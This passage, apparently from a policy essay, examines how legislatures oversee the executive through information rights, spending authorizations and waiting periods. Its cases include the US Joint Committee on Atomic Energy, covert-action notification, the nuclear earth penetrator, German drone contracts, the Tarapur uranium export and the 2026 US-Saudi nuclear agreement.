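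Symington's 1974 bill on yearly reports was meant to narrow that advantage. He had first proposed that the Joint Committee's senators report to the Senate twice in each session. The version Congress passed was meant to help members judge weapons, foreign policy, defense, trade and spending. The Office of Management and Budget acknowledged that many members of Congress felt "inadequately informed". The AEC thought that existing hearings and reports already served the purpose and were readily available to everyone, but a lack of unclassified material was not why Symington had joined the committee. The bill favored open sessions and unclassified documents as far as possible, which suited the public but made the reports unlikely to disclose secrets such as the location of warheads.

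When Congress abolished the Joint Committee, it required agencies to inform other committees instead. *Public Law 95-110* (1977) required the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the licensing of reactors, to keep all the committees with jurisdiction over their work fully and currently informed. The Defense and State Departments had to do the same for the committees responsible for the national security side of nuclear energy. Any agency still had to answer the committees' requests for information. These provisions remain in the U.S. Code.

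Guaranteed information therefore doesn't require a joint committee, or even a single committee. The successor committees did lose the power to classify, which Congress repealed and did not replace. They could still borrow agency staff, but now had to pay for them and get written consent from another committee first. And since each committee's right to information covers only matters within its jurisdiction, an agency can more easily argue that a question belongs to another committee.

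### The same words in intelligence law

Congress used the same phrase in the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980, which required the intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including any significant activity they anticipated. The act stated in law that the duty covered anticipated activities, which the House had said about atomic energy only in a report.

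The hardest cases involve covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad while hiding the United States' role. Since 1974 the president has had to approve each such CIA operation in a formal decision called a finding, and to report it to Congress. The 1980 Act generally required advance notice, with two large exceptions. In extraordinary circumstances the president could limit notice to eight people: the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, and the two parties' leaders in each chamber. The president could also give no advance notice, but then had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

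The Reagan administration interpreted the second exception broadly. In January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding for secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. The committees found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine broke the story. In December the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the word "timely" left the president almost free to choose when to notify Congress. In 1991 Congress responded by requiring written findings and forbidding the president to approve an operation retroactively, but it still didn't define "timely". President George H. W. Bush had said that he would normally expect any delay to last no more than a few days, but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer.

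Telling only the eight leaders reduces the risk of leaks, but it also makes the information much harder to use. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a similarly restricted briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the program without consulting staff. Congress had formally been told, but Rockefeller could do very little about the program. Since 2010 the president has had to tell the rest of the committee that a restricted notice of a covert action exists and give them a general description.

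Recent disputes have often concerned operations outside these rules. In June 2025 the Trump administration told Republican leaders in advance about air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, but the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, learned of them only afterwards. That October Warner protested that officials had briefed Republican senators, but no Democrats, on military strikes against suspected drug boats. In January 2026 the administration did not tell Congress beforehand about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that advance notice would have endangered the mission.

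The rules on covert action exclude traditional military activities, and the general law on the use of force requires a report only within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. Late notice in these cases therefore did not necessarily break the law on covert action. The Defense Department's duty to inform under the 1954 Act was harder to avoid, because it covered a subject, atomic energy, however the department classified an operation. Notifying only one party is a separate problem, because a briefing for the president's allies alone leaves out the people most likely to object. The group of eight at least includes both parties.

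### Signs that the right is failing

Delay is the easiest thing to measure. A committee can log when each important decision was made, when the agency told the committee, and whether the press had already reported it. Ink had to reconstruct these intervals years later, during a confirmation fight, and could not always do so.

The number of requests the committee makes is also informative. Under Strauss the committee demanded more detail as the flow of information shrank, and under McCone members felt less need to probe. A fall in requests may therefore mean that the agency has become more open, but it may also mean that the committee has stopped looking. One way to tell is to find a few decisions through other sources, such as an inspector general or the agency's own files, and check whether the committee had heard about them and about any disagreement inside the agency.

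A committee should worry if it has to pass a formal resolution to get information the law already entitles it to, or if restricted briefings become routine and are never extended to all its members. The rest of the legislature should worry if senior members of related committees start asking for seats on the committee because they can't do their existing jobs without them, a sign the committee itself is badly placed to notice.

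## Giving the committee a hold on spending

The Atomic Energy Acts required the AEC to inform the Joint Committee but set no practical penalty for failing to do so. Power over the agency's spending can provide one, because an agency that needs the committee's support for its next budget has a reason to answer the committee's questions.

Congress can build this hold on spending in stages. It first replaces a permanent authorization with one that expires each year, and bars money for anything the yearly law leaves out. It can then attach conditions to particular sums, withhold money until it receives a report, and make the agency return to Congress before moving money from one purpose to another.

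### How the Joint Committee got its hold, 1946 to 1963

Under the permanent authorization of 1946, the Joint Committee was more often the AEC's ally in budget fights than a check on it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee generally defended the agency against the House Appropriations Committee. It once had to keep the Senate in session until dawn, a day before Congress was due to adjourn, to win a compromise the AEC could accept.

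Congress changed this in three steps. The 1954 Act required authorization for new construction and real estate purchases, and from 1955 the committee wrote a yearly bill. In 1957 Congress widened the requirement. *Public Law 88-72* (U.S. Congress, 1963) then extended it to all of the AEC's activities from January 1, 1964, providing that "no appropriation shall be made to the Commission" unless earlier legislation had authorized it.

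The last step brought most of the AEC's spending into the committee's yearly bill, which until then had left it out. The 1963 law authorized about $173 million for construction, plus smaller sums for reactor projects with utilities and foreign partners. The following year's law, *Public Law 88-332* (U.S. Congress, 1964), authorized $2.64 billion, of which $2.30 billion was for operating expenses. Starting with construction still made sense, since a new plant commits an agency to a program for years.

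The 1963 law, for example, listed projects one by one, from a $17 million fast reactor test facility in Idaho down to $224,000 for classrooms at an elementary school in Los Alamos. The AEC could not start a project if its latest cost estimate exceeded the listed figure by more than 25 percent, or by more than 10 percent for one group of projects, mostly ordinary buildings and utilities. This discouraged the AEC from using a low estimate to win approval, but it did not limit overruns that appeared after work began.

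The law set conditions on the $30 million it authorized for a new type of power reactor, which the AEC would build with a utility or another outside partner. Before signing an agreement, the AEC had to send the Joint Committee the partner's name, a description of the plant and the expected costs, then wait 45 days while Congress was in session. The committee could shorten or waive the wait.

The law also let the AEC act alone in some cases. It could replace a listed weapons-related construction project with an unlisted one that cost no more, without asking the committee, if it certified that the new project was essential to national defense, that changes in weapons or their logistics required it, and that no private supplier would do the work on satisfactory terms. It could also rebuild a seriously damaged plant without new authorization. Exceptions like these matter in a field where needs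 change faster than Congress passes laws, though an agency may overuse them if it alone certifies the need.

Even after 1963, the Joint Committee controlled only authorizations. The House and Senate appropriators could give the AEC less than the committee had authorized. In principle they could also have given it more, since a later law can override an earlier one, so the 1963 rule held only as long as Congress respected it. The Joint Committee's seats on the Senate Appropriations Committee gave it a say in the amounts senators approved, but Green and Rosenthal described its relations with the House appropriators as "stormy".

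The Joint Committee had less trouble with the rest of Congress. Only four yearly authorization bills went to conference, those for fiscal years 1958, 1959, 1962 and 1963, all before the committee's bill covered the AEC's whole budget. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, records that the House passed the AEC authorization in April 1968 by 381 votes to 14. The committee was probably good at anticipating objections, but other members of Congress also had little information with which to challenge it.

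### The nuclear earth penetrator

The Joint Committee's yearly bills mostly supported a program its members wanted to expand. A later dispute over a nuclear weapon shows how legislators can use the same tools to try to stop a program.

In 2003 the Bush administration began studying the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a bomb meant to destroy deep bunkers by burrowing a few meters into rock before exploding. The plan was to put an existing nuclear bomb in a much harder case. The Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters* traces the project through successive budgets. Supporters said the weapon would deter hostile states from relying on bunkers, while critics feared it would make nuclear war more likely. By then, the armed services committees wrote the authorizations for nuclear weapons, and an energy and water subcommittee in each chamber's Appropriations Committee handled the funding.

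| Fiscal year | Planned or requested | Congress provided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $15.0 million | $15.0 million | A late Pentagon study delayed the start, and the agency spent $6.1 million |
| 2004 | $15.0 million | $7.5 million | Congress barred engineering development without specific authorization |
| 2005 | $27.6 million | Nothing | Work stopped |
| 2006 | $4.0 million for the Energy Department and $4.5 million for the Pentagon | Nothing for the nuclear weapon | The Pentagon got $4.0 million to study a conventional penetrator |
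| 2007 | Nothing | Nothing | The agency closed the project |

The first delay came from a reporting requirement in the defense authorization law for 2003. The Pentagon delivered the required study late, which held up the start of work at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the nuclear weapons program. The program lost time and money as a result, a more direct penalty than anything Strauss faced while he ran the AEC.

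In the law for 2004, Congress allowed the study to continue but barred the Energy Secretary from starting engineering development "unless specifically authorized by Congress". This let members find out whether the weapon was feasible without committing to build it. The rule also led to an argument about where a study ends. Representative Ellen Tauscher, a California Democrat, asked whether the "full system test" in the next budget was already development. Linton Brooks, who ran NNSA, replied that the test would use a dummy bomb and was needed to judge feasibility. A similar rule should define the stages by specific activities, such as building or testing a particular component.

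The 2005 budget turned a modest study into a national dispute. NNSA requested $27.6 million for the year, but its five-year projection came to $484.7 million and included development that Congress had not approved. Brooks said the later figures were placeholders, included because the law required five-year projections. Even Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, one of the project's main supporters, complained that "nobody on this committee is voting to do this". Congress had learned of the possible development from the projections before most of the money was due.

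The armed services committees nevertheless authorized the full $27.6 million. The House voted 214 to 204 against an amendment to redirect the money, and the Senate voted 55 to 42 against one to bar its use. But David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House energy and water subcommittee, left the project out of the spending bill, which the House passed 370 to 16. The final spending law contained no money for it. According to the Arms Control Association, Hobson later said that nobody had convinced him the weapon was scientifically possible, or identified a military mission for it.

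The administration tried again for 2006 with a smaller request. The Senate voted 53 to 43 to keep NNSA's $4.0 million, but Hobson again led the opposition and won, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Cuts Nuclear Bunker Buster Again*.

Even a full authorization therefore provided no money without an appropriation. A committee with the Joint Committee's powers can block a program by refusing to authorize it, provided the appropriators respect that decision, but it can't keep a program going if they refuse to fund it. This matters less for a committee that mainly exists to stop dangerous projects than for one that wants to fund safety work.

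Hobson also had to worry that the project might move to another budget. For 2006, the House Armed Services Committee shifted the $4.0 million from NNSA to the Defense Department, outside the jurisdiction of Hobson's subcommittee. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the shift was meant to avoid his subcommittee. Most Democrats on the Armed Services Committee worried that the Pentagon's test could still help with a nuclear weapon. In the end, the appropriators limited the money to conventional weapons. A committee responsible for a technology needs a say over every agency's spending on it, or a refusal in one budget may only move the project to another.

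### Approving contracts one at a time: the German Bundestag

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has more precise control because defense contracts worth more than €25 million need its Budget Committee's approval. The committee decides just before the government commits to a particular supplier and price, whereas a yearly authorization may come long before anyone has negotiated a contract.

On February 25, 2026, the committee considered contracts for loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it and explode. The suppliers were Stark Defence and Helsing, a German company known for military AI. The Bundestag's agenda listed members of five parties, three of them in opposition, to report on the purchase. IMI (2026), a German antimilitarist research group, described this as the first planned purchase of drones designed specifically for attack.

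The committee approved initial drone orders worth €540 million, according to the dpa news agency's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026). Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €540M Medium-Range Loitering Munition Procurement* (2026) reports that the drones were mainly for the German brigade in Lithuania. Prus's *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement* notes that the orders were a small part of a plan that the Defense Ministry originally expected to cost €4.4 billion.

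The committee attached conditions to the rest. DroneXL (2026) reports that each company received a seven-year framework agreement with an initial order of about €269 million. The ministry must report on future spending and needs fresh approval for orders that take the combined total above €2 billion. Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) instead describes a limit of €1 billion for each contract. This gives the same total, but would also stop the ministry from giving one company most of it. Under either version, the ministry would have to return to the committee before it had spent half of the €4.4 billion. Tassev, in the newspaper *junge Welt*, reported that the ministry later asked the committee to approve similar drones from another supplier, Rheinmetall.

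These limits let the army start buying while the committee kept its say over the larger purchase. By the time the ministry reaches the limit, members should know more about how the drones perform. But refusing the rest of the purchase will also be harder, because the army will have trained with the drones and the companies will have built factories or hired staff to make them.

Contract approval can also narrow the discussion to whether a weapon is worth its price. Before the vote, IMI, which opposed the purchase, complained that there was hardly any political debate about such a large change in the kind of weapons Germany used, and that the public argument was about whether the drones worked. A contract is poorly suited to deciding when soldiers may use a weapon or how much it may do without them, so those questions need a separate law or debate. The US Congress could not simply copy the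 German procedure, because under the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling on legislative vetoes, a statute cannot make an executive action depend on a committee's approval.

### Is control through money too blunt and too private?

One objection to relying on money is that a committee can easily stop a project but has more trouble improving it. Hobson, for example, doubted that the earth penetrator was scientifically possible, but his refusal stopped the study that was supposed to find out.

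Legislators can block part of a project while allowing other parts to proceed. The 2004 rule allowed research but blocked development, and the Bundestag's limits allowed a first order while holding back the rest. Congress can also pay for information from someone other than the agency that wants the project. In the law for 2003, it asked for a National Academy of Sciences report on earth penetrators. The report, which came out in April 2005, found that only nuclear weapons could threaten many important bunkers, but that no penetrator could go deep enough to contain the effects of the explosion. An attack near a city could kill or injure anywhere from thousands of people to more than a million. Members could learn this without funding the weapon, although the report could not establish whether NNSA's design would survive hitting rock.

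The second objection, that bargaining over money happens in private, is harder to answer. In late 2004 a dispute over the nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, was holding up the energy spending bill. The Congressional Research Service pieced together the settlement from press reports. Negotiators dropped the earth penetrator and gave Yucca Mountain $577 million, compared with $131 million in the House bill. They also substantially increased funding for three projects at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, both based in Domenici's state. Domenici acknowledged getting the laboratory money in return for letting Hobson cut the weapon. Both chambers had voted that year to keep the authorization of money for the earth penetrator, but neither held a separate vote on dropping its appropriation.

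The Joint Committee's bargaining with the AEC was also largely private. A subcommittee considering extra money for the AEC in October 1963 began its hearings in closed session. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) defended the yearly authorization on the grounds that the committee took testimony in both open and closed hearings, which gave other members information they needed when voting on appropriations. It added that most of its hearings in recent years had been public.

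The best defense of a yearly authorization law is that agencies and legislators will bargain over money anyway, and the law at least makes the result public. During the war, a few congressional leaders hid the atomic bomb's cost under a meaningless heading. In 1963 anyone could read what Congress had authorized for each of dozens of named projects, although a line such as "weapons production, development, and test installations" still revealed little. The law reveals the results of bargaining better than the reasons for them. A newspaper reader in 2004 could see that the earth penetrator had lost its funding but needed reporters to find out what Domenici had received in exchange. A new committee could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons whenever it refuses money or imposes a condition, with a secret annex if necessary.

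### Does the executive spend money as Congress directs?

A hold on spending works only if agencies follow the limits Congress sets. Agencies need some freedom to move money between programs during the year, so spending laws often require them to notify the appropriations committees before they do. Many committees also expect to approve large transfers, but since 1983 that expectation has been backed mainly by custom and by the agencies' need for money the next year.

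Even the legal duty to notify can take a long time to enforce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, lists a case in which the Labor Department moved money in September 2017 without the required notice. That year's spending law required notice of any move that increased a program by $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever was less. In October 2024, seven years later, the department reported to GAO that it had broken the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not made available.

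The best-documented dispute of 2025 and 2026 over an agency moving money against Congress's directions involves the Energy Department. Congress often sets only a broad total in the spending law and divides it among programs in a table in an accompanying statement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*, agencies had always followed these divisions until the Energy Department broke with the practice in its fiscal year 2025 spending plan. Congress had provided $137 million for wind energy and $318 million for solar, according to Sen. Patty Murray's office. Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the appropriations committees, accused the department of moving hundreds of millions of dollars from clean energy to sources that Energy Secretary Chris Wright preferred, and asked GAO to investigate.

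GAO replied in June 2026 in a legal decision, *Department of Energy* (GAO, 2026). A statement that accompanies a law normally has no legal force, but the 2024 spending law required the department to spend money according to a specific column of the table. GAO concluded that this requirement made the figures binding, and that Congress had carried them over into 2025. The table gave $118 million for geothermal energy, whereas the department's budget documents listed about $488 million.

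GAO did not say that the department had broken the law. The department appeared to have committed more than the table allowed in five accounts, but some of the money could have been left over from earlier years or moved under a separate legal authority. GAO asked the department and the Office of Management and Budget for an explanation, but neither had answered by the time it published the decision. *GAO Investigation Requested by Kaptur, Murray Confirms Energy Department Illegally Steered Funding* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Marcy Kaptur, therefore overstates the finding.

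The safest course for drafters of a committee's powers is to put spending limits in the law itself, or to have the law refer to them, as the 2024 law did. Congress can also weaken that protection itself. The 2025 spending law exempted three defense accounts, including the one for nuclear weapons, from the earlier table, so the Energy Department had more freedom to divide money among weapons programs than among wind, solar and geothermal programs.

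The executive can also refuse to spend money, which is called impoundment. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funding can ask Congress to do so and withhold the money for 45 days. If Congress doesn't agree in that time, the president must release it. In a "pocket rescission", the president makes the request so late that the money expires before the 45 days are up. GAO maintains that the Act does not allow this.

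In 2025, President Trump used a pocket rescission, the first in nearly 50 years, to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The Supreme Court declined to block it. *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026) reports that the president's authority over foreign affairs weighed heavily in the decision. According to *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (Executive Watch, 2026), the Court also thought the plaintiffs probably had no right to sue, and it did not decide whether the tactic was legal.

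On September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump announced another pocket rescission, worth $810 million according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). This time the money was for domestic programs, so the Court's concern about foreign affairs would matter less. GAO told Congress on September 29 that the president could not withhold the money past its expiry date. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, expected the courts to settle the matter, while Democrats were trying to tighten the next spending bills.

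GAO's opinions do not force the executive to pay. In 2025, the White House rejected GAO's finding that the administration was illegally withholding other funds (WBHM, *The White House rejects a watchdog finding that it's breaking the law*). The head of GAO can sue to release impounded money, but the money may expire before the lawsuit ends.

Impoundment weakens bargains in which a committee supports a program in return for spending on something else, such as inspectors or safety research, because the president may accept the program and cancel the other spending. It does not weaken the committee's power to refuse money for a weapon. Congress could make pocket rescissions harder by letting the safety money remain available for several years while keeping the authorization yearly. But leftover money makes an agency's spending harder to check, and it was one reason GAO could not say for certain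 whether the Energy Department had broken the law.

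## Requiring decisions to wait for the committee

Control over spending does little to check decisions that cost almost nothing. Sharing atomic secrets with an ally, for example, takes little money and is irreversible. A legislature can require advance review of such decisions, which makes the executive disclose its plan before acting.

### How a waiting period works

A law requiring advance review has to specify which decisions trigger the review. If the trigger depends on a decision's legal form, an agency may avoid review by choosing another form. Bruff and Gellhorn (1977), in *Congressional Control of Administrative Regulation*, examined five federal programs in which Congress could veto an agency's rules. They warned that agencies might stop making general rules and instead set policy through rulings in individual cases, which Congress could not veto. A trigger based on what a decision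 does, such as sending a specified material abroad, is harder to avoid.

The law should also specify what the executive must file. Bruff and Gellhorn found that agencies tended to send Congress position papers defending their choice, with little about the alternatives. The rules for nuclear trade are stricter. They require a separate assessment of whether a deal could help spread nuclear weapons. The executive writes that assessment too, but has to address the main danger in it.

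The length of the wait matters most when the subject is technical. Congress at first gave itself five days to veto exemptions from oil price controls, then extended this to fifteen in 1975. It kept the period short to limit lobbying, but committees could seldom hold hearings and write a report in that time. In 1976 the Federal Energy Administration submitted a complicated rule on payments between oil refiners with little warning. Some congressional staff suspected that the agency wanted the time to run out before anyone could evaluate the rule. Members asked the agency to withdraw it so that they could study it, but the agency refused. Attempts to veto the rule failed in both chambers on the last day.

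A long waiting period delays even the many decisions that nobody opposes. Bruff and Gellhorn pointed to a British practice that reduces this delay by requiring a short wait for every decision and a longer one only if a committee decides to look more closely.

Drafters must also decide which days count toward the waiting period. If calendar days count, the executive can file a plan just before a recess and act before members return. Counting only days when the legislature sits prevents this, but lets legislators stall by adjourning. In 1976 the Federal Election Commission submitted campaign finance rules that would take effect after 30 legislative days unless Congress vetoed them. The commission asked Congress to stay in session long enough for the rules to apply to that year's elections. Congress instead adjourned after 28 days, so the rules lapsed without anyone having to vote against them.

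The law must also say who can object, and what happens if nobody does. Silence usually counts as consent, so opponents have to win a vote before the deadline. Congress has sometimes put the burden on the executive instead, as in the 1970s, when plans for energy rationing needed the approval of both chambers. Courts may also mistakenly treat silence as a sign that Congress thought a decision lawful. In 1975 Congress told courts not to draw that conclusion about education rules it had not objected to.

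### The Joint Committee's waiting periods

From 1951, before the AEC could give another country restricted data, the legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons and materials, it had to submit the plan to the Joint Committee and wait thirty days, counting only days when Congress was in session. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress later extended the requirement to decisions on classifying information about nuclear materials, cooperation agreements with other countries, long-term contracts for electricity, and certain payments to contractors. Other committees had similar powers, but Green and Rosenthal thought none covered so much of an agency's work.

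The 1951 requirement only made the AEC report its plan and wait, but Green and Rosenthal called it a legislative veto because its obvious purpose was to give the committee a chance to block the plan. Since the committee's members would also write the AEC's next bill, the agency had good reason to settle objections before it filed anything. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the committee often got its way using the veto only as a threat.

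Counting vetoes therefore understates the power, as two of Bruff and Gellhorn's cases illustrate. Congress never vetoed the Office of Education's yearly schedules of how much families should contribute to college costs, but the office changed them under congressional pressure every year until 1976. Congress used its veto most on the rules for public access to former President Nixon's papers and tapes, where it had the least success in getting rules it could accept. It vetoed three successive sets, and by the end of 1976 none was in force.

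A committee may have vetoed nothing because agencies fear it or because it approves everything. One way to tell is to compare an agency's early drafts with its final filing and find out who asked for the changes. This is harder for the Joint Committee than for most, because it and the AEC often wanted the same things. An unchanged draft might mean that the AEC had ignored the committee, or that it had known from the start what members would accept.

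Settling matters in advance also made it unclear who was responsible for them. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the Joint Committee, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policies the committee decided and which the AEC did. He wanted the division set by law rather than by personalities and custom. A committee that has helped make a decision also has less reason to investigate when that decision goes wrong.

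### Uranium for Tarapur, 1980

By 1980 Congress had abolished the Joint Committee, and the two chambers had to act together to veto a nuclear export. That year they nearly blocked a shipment of uranium to India.

The fuel was for the Tarapur power station. The United States had promised to supply all of the station's fuel, and India had promised to use no other, according to *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, a message to Congress hosted by The American Presidency Project. But India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. The act required countries that bought American nuclear fuel to accept international safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting checks, on all their peaceful nuclear activities, but India refused.

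The law gave India a grace period before any cutoff. A committee report on the bill, preserved in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an 18-month period that the president could extend by executive order. Congress could then disapprove the order by concurrent resolution. The report named India and South Africa as the countries the requirement would affect most.

India's two applications for fuel dated from September 1978 and August 1979. The State Department argued that the safeguards requirement did not apply to them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licensed nuclear exports, disagreed and voted 5 to 0 against the shipment (League of Conservation Voters, *Nuclear Proliferation*, 1980). President Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski, warned in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*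 that the unanimous vote would make it harder to win over Congress. Representative Jonathan Bingham, a New York Democrat, had already sent word that he would introduce a resolution of disapproval if Carter overrode the commission.

Carter overrode it on June 19, 1980. *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980) authorized the export of 39,718 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and replacement parts for the station. The administration had made its intentions public, so the Senate Foreign Relations Committee began hearings before Carter issued the order and called the deputy secretary of state to testify.

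In September the foreign affairs committees of both chambers voted to disapprove the sale. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sale of A-fuel to India in congressional turndown* (1980) reported that Congress could block the sale only if both chambers voted to reverse Carter's decision before the end of the month. The House passed a resolution of disapproval by 299 votes to 98, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). But the Senate rejected the resolution on September 24 by 48 votes to 46, a count Voteview also gives, so the export could go ahead.

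Time's *Carter Pulls One Out* listed the president's earlier defeats by the regulator, the House committee, the full House and the Senate committee. In total, 345 members of Congress voted to stop the uranium and 146 voted to let it go. If either chamber could have vetoed the order alone, the House would have stopped it. If a committee could have vetoed it, the order would not have reached a floor vote. Under the actual rule, Carter needed to win only the Senate, though he would have lost if two senators had switched sides. These comparisons are rough, because members may vote differently when they know their own chamber can decide the outcome.

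The procedure still forced the administration to defend the export in public for three months. It also gave Congress an expert judgment independent of the officials who wanted the sale. The Joint Committee seldom had such a judgment, because until 1974 the AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. For a new committee, a separate regulator whose refusal sends a decision to the legislature may be more useful than a longer waiting period.

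### Nuclear cooperation agreements today

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires congressional review of all significant agreements for civil nuclear cooperation with other countries, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Because these agreements are not treaties, they do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress has 90 days in session to review an agreement (Lee, Kim and Madhani, 2026, *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress*). The agreement can then take effect without a vote in either chamber, unless Congress has passed a joint resolution against it in that time.

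This is a much weaker check than the one Carter faced. Unlike the concurrent resolution on Tarapur, a joint resolution goes to the president, who is unlikely to sign one that blocks his own agreement. Opponents therefore need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Congress had to give up blocking by concurrent resolution after the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling on legislative vetoes.

The latest agreement to go through this review is a 30-year deal with Saudi Arabia, which President Trump sent to Congress on August 24, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) reports that the deal came with a separate safeguards agreement, an assessment of the risk that it would spread nuclear weapons, and a memorandum from the secretaries of state and energy. Two further letters on how to carry out the agreement, mentioned in the memorandum,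 remain classified.

Even these documents did not settle what Congress was reviewing. Trump insisted that the deal would not proceed unless Saudi Arabia established normal relations with Israel under the Abraham Accords. But the agreement contains no such condition, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). A member who supported the deal only because of that condition would have had to rely on the president's word. A review law could require the executive to file every condition and side agreement before the review period begins.

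The main objections concern enrichment and inspections. The agreement gives Saudi Arabia a possible route to enriching uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. AGSI notes that this would depend on a two-year joint study of whether enrichment made commercial sense. The agreement also does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. Congress had tried to protect that standard in its defense law for fiscal year 2020, which restricted the submission of agreements with countries that had not adopted the protocol. The administration instead negotiated its own inspection arrangement with Saudi Arabia, but the Arms Control Association believes this arrangement covers only a limited number of sites.

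Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, introduced a resolution of disapproval against the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement on October 15. *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Krakoff, 2026), a statement from Merkley's office, warned that the United Arab Emirates could also seek looser terms. The Emirates had accepted stricter limits but can renegotiate if the United States gives a neighbor a better deal. According to *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (Zengerle, 2026), supporters of the agreement replied that its safeguards were adequate and that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy the technology from China.

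On December 8 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up the resolution. Incumbent's *Motion to Proceed to S.J.Res. 221* (2026) shows that three Republicans joined every Democrat present in supporting it. One Democrat, Chris Murphy of Connecticut, was absent after a stroke, but his vote would only have produced a tie, which defeats a motion unless the vice president votes in favor. Even if the motion had passed, the sponsors would have been far short of the two-thirds they needed to override a veto.

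Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026) gave December 14 as the date the agreement would take effect. If that is right, the 90 days of session would span 112 calendar days and still end a few weeks before Democrats, who won both chambers in November's elections, took control of Congress. Zengerle reports that the sponsors planned to return to the subject then, but they would have to undo an agreement already in force, which is usually harder than stopping one. Legislators could avoid this by not counting days between an election and the start of the new legislature, although this would also delay agreements that nobody opposes.

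The review let two members of the minority party get a recorded vote on a matter that the majority could otherwise have ignored, but it gave them little to bargain with. Officials who need only a third of one chamber to sustain a veto have less reason to change an agreement before filing it than the AEC had when it dealt with the Joint Committee.

### Advice without a veto: Sweden and Britain

Legislators can also take part before the executive decides. In Sweden, the Inspectorate of Strategic Products decides whether companies may export arms. Before it rules on an important or unusual case, it consults the Export Control Council, whose members come from the parties in parliament. The council's advice is not binding, and its discussions are confidential.

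This involves the opposition while a sale can still be stopped, without a fixed wait or a public fight. But members who hear about a sale in confidence cannot easily campaign against it, and the agency can point out that it consulted all the parties. An advisory council of this kind works best when officials care about keeping the parties' agreement, because its members have few other ways to influence a decision.

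In 2000, four British House of Commons committees that jointly examined arms exports made a similar proposal, asking to see some licence applications before ministers decided them. The government refused, arguing that this would delay exporters and that ministers were responsible for licensing. Members of Parliament continued to examine licences after the government had granted them.

The objection about delay is the weaker of the two, because a committee could review only the most sensitive applications and work to a deadline. The objection about responsibility resembles Hosmer's complaint about the Joint Committee. Members who have seen a licence in advance and raised no objection will find it awkward to attack the minister later. But members who see licences only after they are granted can't stop the weapons from leaving, even if they can criticize the mistake. That seems the more serious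 problem for technologies whose export can't be reversed.

### Bargaining by staff and interest groups

Advance review can also change who makes policy within a legislature. Bruff and Gellhorn interviewed agency officials and congressional staff about all five programs, and followed each from when Congress gained veto power over it until October 1976. The programs were the oil, election and Nixon rules, college grants, and other federal aid to education.

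Every program led to negotiations between the agency and congressional committees, often conducted mostly by staff. Officials writing the first rules on Nixon's papers met Senate committee staff twelve to fifteen times and revised their draft after each meeting. They also went through it line by line with House staff. Only five or six disputed issues remained when the rules formally reached Congress. Full chambers seldom voted on whether to veto a rule, so a committee, or sometimes a single chair, often exercised the power of Congress.

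The negotiations also gave interest groups a second chance to influence a rule. Agencies usually had to publish proposed rules and invite public comments, but a group with allies on a committee could then lobby them in private. The Federal Energy Administration anticipated this pressure when it wrote a 1976 rule ending an exemption that had given some small refiners a windfall. To win those refiners' support, the agency also doubled a price advantage that all small refiners enjoyed.

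People without a lobby could lose from such bargains. One year, senators wanted the college grant rules to exclude more of the value of a family's farm, and House members wanted them to exclude more of the value of its home. The Office of Education satisfied both groups, which reduced the grants for other applicants. Bruff and Gellhorn thought the change affected too many people too slightly for anyone to complain loudly.

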